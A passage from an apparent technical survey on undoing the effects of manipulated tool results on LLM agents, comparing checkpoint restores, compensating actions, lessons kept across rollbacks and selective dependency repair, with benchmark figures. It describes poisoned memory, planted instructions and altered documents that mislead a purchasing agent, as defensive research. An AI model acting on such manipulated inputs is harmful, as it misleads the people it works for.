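Sagas did badly because they act only after the email has been sent. Two other methods that hold emails back also sent no mistaken emails, but they required 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. All the methods delivered the 500 correct emails. The 300 mistaken emails in the third row show how much Atomix depends on the developer to tell it which actions are irreversible.

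All of these failures were ordinary breakdowns that the software detected while the task was still open. People often discover a manipulated result after the transaction has committed, when Atomix treats even reversible actions as final. Staging helps against manipulation only if someone holds the action long enough to discover the problem. For example, a buyer could hold every large order for a day, but might lose the stock to another customer.

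### Recognising a repeated request

Software may retry or reverse an action without confirmation that the first attempt worked. If an agent pays a deposit and the connection drops before the reply arrives, a second attempt could pay it twice. An idempotency key prevents this. The key is a unique label that the sender attaches to the request and the server stores with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the server returns the stored result without repeating the action. Refunds need keys as much as payments do, because the connection can also drop during a compensating action.

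Idempotency keys are less reliable with agents. Ordinary software can resend an identical request, but a language model writes the request again. Wang and colleagues point out that the new version may differ in content and form, so a key derived from the original may not match. A harness could instead attach the key to the planned step, provided it can tell that the agent is repeating that step. Ding and colleagues recommend recording irreversible effects and replaying the record, since an agent restored from a checkpoint may otherwise send a payment twice.

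### Restoring the environment but keeping the transcript

*Planarian* comes closest to the full approach, because it reverses the agent's effects, leaves its transcript alone and tells it what happened. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and Planarian saves the sandbox's files and running processes at chosen points. For remote services it relies on compensating actions, which the prototype supports only for SQL databases. It saves the affected rows before each change and records which rows are new afterward. Both steps run in the same transaction as the change, so the change can't be committed without an undo record. Planarian rejects any request that it has no way to reverse.

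During a rollback, Planarian undoes the database changes in reverse order and restores the local files and processes. This removes any notes file that the agent wrote in the sandbox after the saved point. The designers chose to keep the transcript so that the agent can learn from failed attempts. Planarian also gives the harness a description of the restored state and of what happened the last time the agent continued from there, so that the harness can add it to the agent's context.

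Within 100 steps of the game Mario, an agent that could roll back in this way scored 15 times as high as one that couldn't. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, it scored 1.4 times as high. The ability to roll back added only 1% to 3% to the completion time of system and database administration tasks.

The game scores are only weak evidence that an agent can correct its own analysis. Part of the gain came from restarting near the point of failure instead of at the beginning of the game. The character's death also signaled the failure immediately, and nobody had planted false information in the agent's transcript.

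### Effects that nobody can recall

Supporters of this approach accept that some effects are permanent. Fokou gives sent emails, published messages and calls to other companies' services as examples, and recommends that a person approve irreversible external actions in advance. Patil and colleagues propose damage confinement for such cases. A user could, for instance, allow an agent to read emails but not send them. Neither measure helps once confidential data has left the company.

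Even a reversible action can have permanent consequences if other people see it before it is reversed. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that a reservation is visible to the provider as soon as the agent makes it. In the supplier example, cancelling the order would not undo what people did after seeing it. B may already have bought steel for 10,000 parts, or one of the buyer's colleagues may have told C that the contract is gone.

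Compensating actions can also fail or cost money, as when a hotel charges a cancellation fee. If a task includes two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail. Mohammadi and colleagues note that software outside the services involved can't prevent this. Atomix reports such cases to the operator instead of treating the rollback as complete.

None of this favours cleaning up the agent's reasoning instead, since deleting a transcript doesn't recall an email either.

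### The agent has to reason soundly once corrected

The approach requires an agent that responds well to correction. Besides accepting that B's defect rate is 8%, the agent has to work out which of its earlier steps depended on the false figure, including the decision to skip C's sheet, and correct both its answer and its long-term memory. It may have to do this without knowing the true figure.

The failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied give some reason for doubt. They had an AI model annotate 95 of these runs, from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared in the trajectory before the task failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the faulty state.

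These figures probably make agents look worse than they are. The sample consists of failures, so it leaves out every run in which an agent noticed its mistake and then succeeded. Agents can also overlook evidence in a long transcript more easily than a direct message from the operator. But the transcript in which the agent compared the suppliers and chose B can still influence it after it reads the operator's message.

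## The case for restoring the whole agent to an earlier checkpoint

Until the purchasing agent opened B's data sheet, its run was identical to the clean run. If the operator saved the agent's full state just before that step, they can restore the saved copy and discard everything after it. This removes the $9.84 total, the entry in long-term memory and the sub-agent's draft terms. It also undoes the agent's decision to skip C's sheet. The operator doesn't need to find these effects, or even know they exist.

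Suppose the manipulated result arrives at step $t$, and the operator has a checkpoint from an earlier step $k$. Nothing at step $k$ can depend on a result that arrives later, so a complete copy from step $k$ contains no descendants of the manipulated result. An agent that continues from this copy is in the same position as the clean agent was at step $k$.

In the earlier example, an operator who searched the agent's records for two false numbers repaired only four of seven descendants. An operator with a complete checkpoint needs to know only when the manipulated result arrived, not whether the attacker planted an instruction or a false figure, or how far its influence had spread.

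Someone still has to correct B's sheet or block access to it, because the restored agent will otherwise read 0.8% again.

### What a checkpoint has to contain

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that when agents worked only with text, the software could roll them back simply by cutting off the end of the prompt. But a coding agent also deletes files and installs packages, and shortening its transcript doesn't reverse those changes.

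Restoring the files isn't enough either, because running programs keep information in memory. If the software restores the files but leaves a program running, the program's memory may still hold the contents of files that no longer exist. If it restores only the program, the program will work on files that have changed since its memory was saved. Dong and colleagues therefore save files and program memory at the same moment and restore them together.

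The operator also has to restore the agent's other stored data to the same step as the transcript. If the operator restored the transcript but not the long-term memory, the purchasing agent would lose its comparison of suppliers but keep a note that B is reliable and cheapest. A full checkpoint would therefore contain the transcript, private reasoning, notes and files, long-term memory, the state of every sub-agent and the local environment. The KV cache on the model's server has to match too, since cached computations can remain after the text is restored.

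### How AgentRewind goes back

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that restores an agent's context and its files together. Each time the model is about to make a decision, AgentRewind saves a checkpoint

$$d_t = (c_t, s_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the agent's context and $s_t$ is the state of its workspace, the folder in which it keeps its files. It also records a summary of what happened between each checkpoint and the next.

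The agent decides when to go back. If it concludes it can't make further progress, it looks through the summaries and chooses an earlier checkpoint $d_k$. It also writes down what it has learned, such as which of its ideas turned out to be wrong. AgentRewind then stops the run, returns the workspace to $s_k$ and the context to $c_k$, and adds the agent's lessons to the restored context. AgentRewind copies the earlier tool results from its log instead of running the tools again, so it doesn't repeat old network requests.

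To test the system, Zhuang and colleagues created 82 long engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist of 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed. A run ended in failure if the agent got stuck on the same requirement five times in a row.

In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of image files. Six were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way, but the agent ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting and overwrote them. An agent that carried on from there made new malformed files but couldn't reproduce the originals. Another restarted from the beginning 26 times, which brought back the six files but threw away the finished repairs, and no attempt met every requirement. The agent with AgentRewind returned to just before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs and completed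 the task.

Across all 82 tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded far more often with AgentRewind than when it carried on after each failure. Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewind (the agent carries on) | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No lessons from earlier attempts | 51.2% |

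Restoring the files but not the context, which is close to an output-level undo, did barely better than no rewind. This is good evidence for restoring the context too, although it comes from one model and concerns the agent's own mistakes. Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewind. In one, only the context is restored, so the agent works from a transcript that no longer matches its files.

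Rewinding also helped agents that were already stuck. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 failed runs and let the agent try again from the point of failure. It completed the task in 8% of runs when it carried on and in 30% when it could rewind.

### Letting a second model decide

An agent that doesn't notice its mistake won't ask to go back. *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes GA-Rollback, which uses a second model to check for mistakes. The generator performs the task, and the assistant reviews each action and its result. If the assistant finds a mistake, it identifies the earliest wrong action and explains the problem. The software then resets the environment to the start and repeats all the actions before the wrong one. The generator chooses its next action again, with the explanation in its prompt.

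Unnecessary rollbacks waste work, so the software ignores low-confidence feedback from the assistant. Feedback counts as low-confidence if the average probability that the assistant gave to the words it wrote is below 0.93. In simulated household tasks, the assistant also waits until the generator has taken six actions, so that the generator can explore first.

Li and colleagues tested three fairly small models on household tasks, number puzzles and online shopping. They compared GA-Rollback with Reflexion, in which the agent writes itself a lesson and then retries the whole task.

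| Model | Neither method | Reflexion | GA-Rollback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 21.5% | 27.6% | 25.7% | 30.0% |
| GLM4 9B | 35.2% | 39.5% | 40.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 39.2% | 50.1% | 48.8% | 53.8% |

These are average success rates over the three kinds of task. Rollback alone did about as well as a second attempt with a lesson, and combining the two did best. But on the number puzzles, Qwen2.5 14B used about 3.6 times as many tokens with GA-Rollback and took five times as long.

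The results depended heavily on how well the assistant could find mistakes. With the same generator, the success rate on the number puzzles was 6.8% with a 0.5-billion-parameter assistant and 19.4% with a 72-billion-parameter one.

Repeating earlier actions is a risky way to restore an agent after an attack. In a live environment, repeating an order places a second one. An attacker could also alter a web page between the original run and the repeat, and so introduce a manipulated result into a part of the run that had been clean. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some real environments don't allow a full rollback, and recommend extra checks before irreversible actions.

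### Fast copies of the sandbox

A saved copy of the sandbox avoids repeating anything, but ordinary copying is slow. Dong and colleagues found that most of this copying is unnecessary because little changes between steps. In the coding tasks they studied, an average step changed about 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of the file system.

DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes. It stores files in layers. At each checkpoint, it freezes the layer the agent has been writing to and adds an empty one on top, so it can go back just by switching to the older layers. It also keeps a frozen copy of the running program and can start a new running copy from it almost immediately. If it has discarded the frozen copy to save memory, it can use a slower one on disk.

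| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 2 ms |
| E2B, a sandbox service | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| Copying the files and repeating the actions | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

Dong and colleagues designed DeltaBox for agents that try many possible solutions and constantly backtrack. An operator who rolls back once after an attack can easily wait half a second, but the time it takes to save a checkpoint still matters because it determines how often the harness can save one. DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the model's response, so saving a checkpoint after every action causes no delay.

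Storing so many checkpoints is harder. In one test without limits, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can delete checkpoints that the agent's search will never return to, but an operator might need one of those after discovering an attack.

Crab, another recent system, addresses the same problem by varying how detailed each checkpoint is. According to Dong and colleagues, it decides the level of detail by monitoring the agent's activity through the operating system. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) adds that Crab gives a restored agent stored responses for actions it has already completed, so that it doesn't repeat them.

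### What current tools restore

Existing tools save different parts of an agent's state. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) distinguishes tools that save the agent framework's own records, the workspace, or the whole running environment. The table combines that paper's description of E2B with what Dong and colleagues report about the framework LangGraph and two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands.

| Tool | Restores | Leaves alone |
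|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The agent's logical state, such as its place in a task | Files and programs changed by the agent's commands |
| SWE-agent and OpenHands | Files in the code repository, using Git | Running programs |
| AgentRewind | The agent's context and workspace files | Running programs, external services |
| E2B | Files, running programs and memory in the sandbox | Everything outside the sandbox |
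| DeltaBox | Files in the task's repository, running programs | Other files, the operating system's kernel, external services |

None of these tools restores everything, so an operator may have to combine them. For example, Dong and colleagues connected DeltaBox to LangGraph so that LangGraph kept the agent's logical state and DeltaBox kept its files and programs. This works only if both tools return to the same step, and *Safe to Resume?* warns that some current designs restore different parts of an agent independently.

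If the purchasing agent's long-term memory is on a separate server, most of these tools will leave "B is reliable and cheapest" in place. They also won't reverse the order. The operator needs a compensating action to cancel it, and a way to tell the restored agent what it has already done. Otherwise, the agent may repeat a payment, which is one of the security problems *ACRFence* (2026) tries to prevent.

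### Going back with a lesson

An agent that makes an honest mistake may well repeat it if it is restored with no memory of the failure. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) restores the environment and the agent's context but lets the agent keep a written lesson. AgentRewind does this too, but Yu and colleagues pay closer attention to what the lesson may contain.

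In their system, a reviewer model checks the run whenever the agent asks to go back, and also at regular intervals. If the reviewer lets the agent continue, it gives the situation an urgency score $\rho$ between 0 and 1, which sets the number of steps until the next scheduled review:

$$L = L_{\min} + (1 - \rho)(L_{\max} - L_{\min}).$$

By default, the most urgent cases get another review after four steps and the least urgent after eight.

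If the reviewer decides to roll back, a selector looks for the part of the run that probably caused the failure. Within that part, it chooses the latest checkpoint at which the obstacle is gone, so the agent keeps as much good work as possible.

The lesson contains the task's objective, general knowledge about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and an explanation of the latest failure. It leaves out the agent's current situation, because the rollback may have changed it. For example, an agent that picked up a key before the rollback may no longer have it. A later attempt can use the fact that the key was in a drawer, but not the claim that the agent is holding it.

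Yu and colleagues tested three models on household tasks, science experiments and general research questions. On average, their method beat the best competing method by 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also tested the method's two main parts separately on the science experiments with DeepSeek-V3.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 67.9% |
| Rollback without a lesson | 69.4% |
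| Lesson without a rollback | 70.5% |
| Both | 76.8% |

Their tests also show that a rollback method can hurt performance. GA-Rollback lowered DeepSeek-V3's average success rate across the three benchmarks from 62.9% to 47.7%. On the science experiments, it rolled back about three times per task, while Yu and colleagues' method did so about once.

### When the agent that writes the lesson was misled

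A lesson can carry a manipulation back past the checkpoint. Suppose the purchasing agent orders from B, learns that B can't deliver on time, and decides to go back to the start of its comparison. It first writes a lesson for itself. As far as it knows, C has been too expensive all along, so it might write, "Don't open C's data sheet. C can't beat the best price."

The rollback removes the false figure, but the lesson brings back a conclusion based on it. The lesson is a descendant of the manipulated result, and it becomes residue because the system stores it outside the checkpoint. The memory that Yu and colleagues designed can hold such conclusions, since it records options that the evidence seems to have ruled out.

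Their rules for what the lesson may contain probably wouldn't prevent this. The rules require the agent to recheck observations that depended on actions the rollback has undone. But the agent got the false defect rate by reading a document. The rollback doesn't change that document, so the agent has no reason to treat the figure as outdated.

Both Zhuang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues measured how well agents recover from their own mistakes. Neither group planted false data and checked whether it survived in a lesson, so their success rates can't show whether lessons are safe after an attack. To test this directly, a researcher could give an agent a false result, let it write a lesson, and return the agent to an earlier checkpoint with the lesson kept and the false result corrected. The researcher could then compare the agent's choices with those of an agent that returned without a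 lesson.

It would be safer to let the operator write the lesson, because a note that someone altered B's data sheet and that the true defect rate is 8% comes from outside the misled run. The agent may not even need the note, since correcting the data sheet removes the cause of the error. By contrast, the same model is likely to repeat an honest mistake unless something warns it, which may be why AgentRewind did so badly without lessons.

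### Agents that have to find their own way back

Sometimes there is no saved copy to return to. An agent that works through a screen, mouse and keyboard often operates programs and websites that the operator can't save or reset. It might still go back by reversing its own steps, for example by closing a window or deleting text.

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can return to an earlier state. They stopped successful runs on Linux and Windows desktops partway through, had an agent take one or more wrong steps, and then gave the agent a chance to go back. The attempt succeeded if the screen looked almost the same as before and the remaining steps of the original run worked from there. The second condition helped catch hidden changes, such as an altered settings file.

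Agents that were not told to go back rarely did. On the Linux tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned to the earlier state in 27% of cases when it had two steps to do so, but in only 6% when it had ten. Agents probably used the extra steps to continue with the task, which took them further from the earlier state. EvoCUA-32B, a model trained to operate computers, succeeded in less than 1% of cases on average.

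Telling the agents to return to a particular state raised the success rate by an average of 18 percentage points, so they have some ability to go back that they don't normally use. EvoCUA-32B improved much less than the general-purpose models. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on runs that only move forward may weaken this ability.

Even with instructions, the agents often ended up in a state that was only roughly right and then acted as if it were exactly right. In one case, a terminal window covered the screen, but the agent tried to scroll through a font menu that was no longer visible. When Bang and colleagues added this kind of recovery to complete tasks, two models did slightly better and two slightly worse, and most differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

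The conditions were easy in one respect, because the agent was told which state to return to and the main tests involved only one or two wrong steps. An operator who needs to remove a manipulation from a long run should therefore not rely on the agent to retrace its steps.

### What a long rewind costs

A restore discards good work along with bad. Suppose an agent saves a checkpoint every 10 steps, reads an altered document at step 205, and has reached step 1,000 when the operator finds out. The operator has to return to step 200 and loses 800 steps. With a checkpoint after every step, the operator could return to step 204 but would still lose 796. Frequent checkpoints hardly help here, because almost all of the loss comes from the delay in discovering the attack.

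The agent can repeat some of the lost work, such as looking up the delivery address, but it can't always repeat a conversation with a customer or get yesterday's price again. If the agent has worked on other tasks since the checkpoint, a full restore also removes what it learned from those.

In the experiments on honest mistakes, agents usually got a clear sign that something was wrong, such as a failed requirement. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind needs an outside check to detect when an agent is stuck. The purchasing agent never gets stuck, so it has no reason to go back until someone discovers the defects.

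By the time the buyer notices the defective parts, there may be no clean checkpoint left. Chronicle, the snapshot component that Fokou described, deletes its copies after 30 days by default. If the buyer notices six weeks after the order, every remaining copy will be too recent. Even a checkpoint from before the order may be unsafe if the agent's long-term memory already contained something false.

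The first bad step is difficult to locate, so the operator may not know exactly when the manipulated result arrived. Yu and colleagues choose the latest checkpoint that seems to avoid the problem, which makes sense after an honest mistake. After an attack, going back too little is more dangerous than going back too far, because a checkpoint that already contains the manipulated result will restore it. A cautious operator would therefore choose an older checkpoint.

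But going back too far can be worse than not going back at all. Zhuang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. It completed 78.7% of tasks when it carried on after a failure, 83.1% with AgentRewind, and only 70.8% when it returned to the beginning each time, even though it kept its lessons from earlier attempts.

An operator could try to reduce the loss by copying useful work into the restored agent. The delivery address, for example, is safe to keep. But to know that, the operator has to check that the address didn't depend on the manipulated result, and a full restore was meant to avoid that kind of checking.

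## The case for repairing only what depended on the manipulated result

In the 1,000-step run with an altered document at step 205, a checkpoint restore would discard about 800 steps. If only 30 of those steps used the document, the other 770 or so were sound.

Selective repair withdraws and redoes the 30 steps and keeps the rest, including any work the agent couldn't repeat. Every day of unrelated work before someone discovers the attack increases what a restore would destroy, but not what selective repair has to redo.

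Software that repairs only the affected steps needs a record of what each step depended on. Researchers worked on how to track such dependencies in databases and reasoning programs long before language models existed.

### Databases and servers after an attack

In *Recovery from Malicious Transactions* (2002), Paul Ammann, Sushil Jajodia and Peng Liu asked how to repair a database that people have kept using after an attacker changed it. Ordinary recovery undoes only transactions that failed partway, so it leaves the attacker's completed transaction in place. Restoring a backup from before the attack would remove that transaction, but also every honest transaction made since the backup.

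Their answer relies on what each transaction read. Transaction $T_j$ depends on $T_i$ if $T_j$ reads an item that $T_i$ was the last to change.

Suppose an attacker adds a false $1,000 to account X. A later transaction pays interest on X into account Y, and another moves money between two unrelated accounts. The interest payment depends on the false deposit, so the software undoes both and leaves the unrelated transfer alone. It then looks for transactions that read Y's balance, then for transactions that read the results of those, and so on until it finds no more. Database logs normally record what a transaction wrote but not what it read, so Ammann and colleagues also had to find a way to collect information about reads.

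Retro, which Taesoo Kim, Xi Wang and colleagues presented in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010), extends the idea to a whole computer. It records a graph of the computer's actions and the files and programs they involved. After an attack, it restores the damaged files to earlier versions, skips the attacker's action, and re-runs the legitimate actions that the attack influenced.

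Tracking dependencies by whole file would re-run far too much. If an attacker adds an account to the password file, every later login reads a file that the attacker changed, so everything those users did appears to depend on the attack. Retro instead checks whether the entry each login looked up would differ without the attacker's account. A legitimate user's entry would be the same, so Retro leaves that user's session alone. Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks, and it often repaired the computer without the user's help. Recording the graph slowed the computer by 35% to 127% and produced 4 to 150 GB of logs a day.

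### Beliefs stored with their reasons

Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that stores the reasons for each of its beliefs and withdraws a belief when its reasons fail. A belief is "in" if the program currently holds it and "out" if it doesn't. Each reason consists of a list $I$ of beliefs that must be in and a list $O$ of beliefs that must be out. If $J(n)$ is the set of reasons for belief $n$, then

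$$n \text{ is in} \iff \text{for some } (I, O) \in J(n), \text{ all of } I \text{ is in and all of } O \text{ is out}.$$

Doyle also ruled out circular reasons, so that two beliefs can't support each other with nothing else beneath them.

The list $O$ allows a belief to stand until the program receives information that defeats it. A purchasing agent built this way could believe that B's defect rate is 0.8% because B's data sheet gives that figure, as long as "someone altered B's sheet" is out. When the operator adds that someone did alter the sheet, the defect rate goes out, and so do the $9.84 total and "B is cheapest". If the agent also had an independent inspection report that gave 0.8%, the defect rate would have another reason and stay in.

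The same scheme covers the unopened sheet. Suppose the agent stored "C can't win" along with its reason, that C's list price is above $9.84. When the agent retracts the total, it also retracts "C can't win" and no longer has a reason to skip the sheet.

Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) describes a program that stores the assumptions behind each belief instead of its immediate reasons. "B's total is $9.84" would have the label {B's sheet is accurate}, and "B is cheaper than A" would have {A's sheet is accurate, B's sheet is accurate}. To drop an assumption, the program ignores every belief that can't be derived without it. It doesn't have to retrace any reasoning, and it can restore the beliefs just as easily if the report of tampering turns out to be wrong. But the labels can become very large, because even ten assumptions form 1,024 possible sets.

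### The repair algorithm

An agent's harness could combine these ideas as follows.

1. Build a graph with a node for every tool result, calculation, decision, stored note and action. Draw an arrow from each node to everything that used it.
2. Mark every node that the arrows lead to from the manipulated result, directly or through other nodes.
3. Withdraw the marked nodes, so that the agent can't read them. If one is an external action such as an order, put it on hold where possible.
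4. Correct the manipulated result, or mark it as unknown, and re-run the marked steps in order so that each one receives repaired inputs.
5. If a step gives the same value as before, keep it, and don't re-run anything whose inputs have all stayed the same.

Because of the last rule, the harness may re-run far fewer steps than it marked. Let $r$ be the manipulated result and $C$ the set of nodes whose value has changed. The harness starts with $C = \{r\}$ and re-runs a marked node $v$ only if at least one of its inputs is in $C$. It then adds $v$ to $C$ if

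$$v_{\text{new}} \neq v_{\text{old}}.$$

If the graph is complete, every step always gives the same output for the same inputs, and the operator knows the true value, then $C$ ends up as exactly the set of descendants.

### Repairing the order for 10,000 parts

The obvious arrows are data dependences, where the content of one item went into another. B's defect rate went into B's total, the total went into the ranking of suppliers, and the ranking went into the memory note, the draft terms and the order. The algorithm marks all five items derived from the defect rate. The delivery address also went into the order, but no arrow leads from B's sheet to the address, so the algorithm keeps it.

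The harness now corrects B's defect rate to 8% and re-runs the marked steps. B's total becomes $12.00, and the agent ranks the two suppliers whose totals it has. A ranks first, as it would have if the operator had only struck out B. The order is still wrong, even though the repair reached every item that contained or used the false figure.

The graph also needs control dependences, which run from a decision to the steps it caused or prevented. The agent didn't open C's sheet because C's list price of $9.90 was higher than the $9.84 total. With that decision in the graph, the harness reruns it and compares $9.90 with the best total so far, which is now A's $10.30. The agent then opens the sheet, and the graph gains nodes that weren't in the original run.

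| Step | Repair with data dependence only | Repair with control dependence too |
|---|---|---|
| B's total | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| Decision about C's sheet | Not reconsidered | Open it |
| C's total | Missing | $10.20 |
| Ranking | A is cheapest | C is cheapest |
| Memory note and draft terms | Name A | Name C |
| Order | From A, for $103,000 | From C, for $102,000 |
| Delivery address | Kept | Kept |

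An ordinary log contains only the steps the agent took, so the harness can record a control dependence of this kind only if the agent also writes down what it decided against and why.

The rule about unchanged values matters when the manipulation was small. Suppose B's true defect rate were 0.9%. B's total would be $9.87, still below C's list price, so the agent would still skip C's sheet and choose B. The harness would correct the total and any message that quoted it, and keep the note, the terms and the order. An operator who had cancelled the order immediately would have had to place it again.

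### Repairs that last and repairs that don't

In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built something close to this algorithm for agents with long-term memory. The harness records which memories, tool results and earlier claims the agent cited at each step. Given a list of faulty memories, the software deletes them, follows the citations forward to find the affected steps, and re-runs those that could have influenced the final answer. It doesn't mark steps as affected merely because they came later.

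They tested the method with GPT-4o on 150 shopping, travel and customer-support tasks, each with one to three faulty memories. When a repair produced the right answer, they loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and repeated the user's last request to see if the mistake came back. The last column of the table combines the two results.

| Method | Steps re-run | Right answer after repair | Right answer after repair and on the repeat |
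|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 6.1% | 40.7% | 32.7% |
| Let a language model judge what to repair | 21.7% | 77.3% | 68.0% |
| Selective repair | 12.3% | 85.3% | 62.7% |
| Selective repair of memory, but re-run almost every step | 75.5% | 84.0% | 78.0% |

Re-running six times as many steps produced no more right answers the first time, which supports the claim that most of a run is sound. But the broader re-run was much better at stopping the mistake from returning, which a rollback is supposed to do. Some steps that the selective method left alone evidently mattered to what the agent did next. The mistake returned most often when the agent had failed to delete or update out-of-date memories, coming back after 78.1% of successful repairs in that group.

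Selective repair did best on 50 further tasks that Wang and colleagues adapted from an existing benchmark. It answered 68% of them correctly and 64% correctly again on the repeat, compared with 54% and 52% for the next best method. Each figure comes from a single run, and in both experiments the software was told in advance which memories were faulty.

The method borrows the principle that a belief survives if it has independent support, but applies it loosely. In Doyle's system, each reason is enough by itself to justify a belief, whereas Wang and colleagues keep an affected step if it cites even one unaffected source. In their example, a plan that fixes both a destination and a budget survives even if a sound source supports only the destination. Of 143 memories derived from affected steps, 141 passed this kind of test, and the software quarantined none of them.

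The same rule would fail in the supplier example. The agent's comparison of A and B cites A's total, which is correct, so the comparison would count as supported even though the figure for B is false. The note "B is reliable and cheapest" would stay too. A stricter rule would keep a conclusion only if it still followed from the sound sources alone. This one wouldn't, because A's total can't show whether B is cheaper. But the loose rule doesn't explain why mistakes came back in the experiment, since dropping it left the recurrence rate almost unchanged.

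*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the order of withdrawal and repair. Its system blocks every descendant of a bad source before it repairs any of them. Otherwise, the purchasing agent could start another task and read the old note about B while the harness was still recomputing the ranking. The system then builds replacements from sound material and releases each one only if that replacement and everything it relies on have passed a set of tests.

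Not every replacement is worth the cost. If repair $i$ has value $w_i$ and cost $c_i$, the system chooses the set $S$ of repairs with the largest

$$\sum_{i \in S} (w_i - \lambda c_i),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. If $S$ contains a repair, it must also contain the other repairs on which that one relies. This recovered more than 90% of what the system could recover by attempting every repair, at 57% to 76% of the cost.

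When the records of which items came from which were complete, no affected item stayed in use. This follows from the design, but it is still a large improvement on six existing memory systems, which left 69.8% to 94.3% of affected items available to the agent. The result depends heavily on complete records. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of affected items stayed in use, because a missing link also hides the items further down the chain.

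Recomputing the withdrawn items was much harder than blocking them. On tool-use tasks, when the system had a corrected source, attempting every repair replaced 48.8% of the descendants that seemed repairable. When the source was deleted instead, that fell to 24.6%. On tasks with long memory histories, the figures were 35.6% and 5.5%. An operator who knows that B's sheet is false but doesn't know the true defect rate should therefore expect much of what depended on the sheet to stay withdrawn.

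### Groups of agents

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar procedure to agents that work on a problem together over several rounds. Each node in its graph is the state of one agent in one round, with arrows to the same agent's next state and to any agent that used its message. A trained model explores the suspicious parts of the graph, and another model classifies which states are harmful. PropGuard treats a harmful state with no harmful state before it as a source. It repairs the source, for example by removing a planted instruction or cleaning a poisoned memory, and then re-runs everything downstream in order.

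The table shows how often groups of GPT-4o-mini agents withstood an attack. For the middle column, Yan and colleagues directly removed the suspicious parts instead of using the repair.

| Attack | No defence | Removal only | Repair and re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts | 55.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Tool attacks | 51.7% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Poisoned memory | 53.3% | 85.0% | 93.3% |

Removing bad material clearly helps, and recomputing what depended on it helps further. But PropGuard isn't always very selective. In one case in the paper, an attacker controlled three of eight agents, which persuaded the whole group to accept the wrong answer to a question about logical fallacies. One of the three could message all seven other agents. If they all used its first message, every agent's state from the next round on depended on the attack. PropGuard would then keep only the honest agents'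 opening answers, much as restoring the end of the opening round would. The re-run still brought the group back to the right answer.

*ReAgent* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) checks for contradictions rather than attacks. It divides the work of answering a question among several agents. One splits the question into parts, another searches for evidence on each part, and a verifier checks that the evidence is consistent. In the paper's example, one source gives Sacramento's population as 508,000 and another gives it as 1.5 million. The verifier returns to an earlier consistent state and discards the unreliable figure. When backtracking invalidates a piece of evidence, the search agent repeats the search only for that part of the question.

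If a contradiction involves several agents, ReAgent's supervisor looks for the smallest set of statements that can't all be true, so that removing any one of them would resolve the conflict. Truth maintenance systems handle contradictions in a similar way, and Zhao and colleagues cite Doyle's work on them. But ReAgent's remedy is broader than Doyle's, because it can return all the agents to an earlier step and discard everything they have added since, including work unrelated to the conflict.

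On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, ReAgent with GPT-4o gave exactly the right answer 63.0% of the time. It scored 59.7% with only local backtracking, 42.7% with only group-wide backtracking, and 38.1% with neither, so the narrower repairs seem to account for most of the improvement. However, the paper also reports 38.1% for GPT-4o alone, and DeepSeek-V3's scores alone and in ReAgent without backtracking match too. Part of the apparent gain from backtracking may therefore come from ReAgent's searches and division of labour.

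Zhao and colleagues didn't test ReAgent against an attacker. ReAgent probably wouldn't have helped the buyer, because B's false defect rate didn't contradict anything else the agent had read.

### Rolling back only the memory

Another way to limit the damage from a rollback is to confine it to one store. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a complete copy of an agent's long-term memory every time the agent writes to it. A user can ask in ordinary language to undo something, and the software searches short descriptions of the saved versions, restores the best match and discards the later versions.

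ChronoMem returns the agent's memory to an earlier checkpoint, but doesn't touch its files or orders. If the purchasing agent saved the delivery address after its note about B, restoring the memory to a point before the note would delete the address too. Avoiding this would require a record of which entries were derived from which others, as in MemoRepair.

Su and colleagues tested memory rollback by having an agent read a long conversation, rolling its memory back to an earlier point, and asking questions that it should answer as if the rest had never happened. With the model Llama-3.1-8B, the answers scored 36.1% on a measure of overlap with the correct ones. When the agent had the full conversation and was told to behave as if rolled back, it scored 19.3%. This is some evidence that removing bad material works better than telling the model to disregard it, though the models tested were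 small.

The software was weakest at choosing the version from a description. Its first choice was right in 20.5% of cases on one benchmark and 33.4% on another. After an attack, a version that is slightly too recent still contains the false entry. An operator who knows the exact version can restore it without a search.

### A model reads its whole prompt

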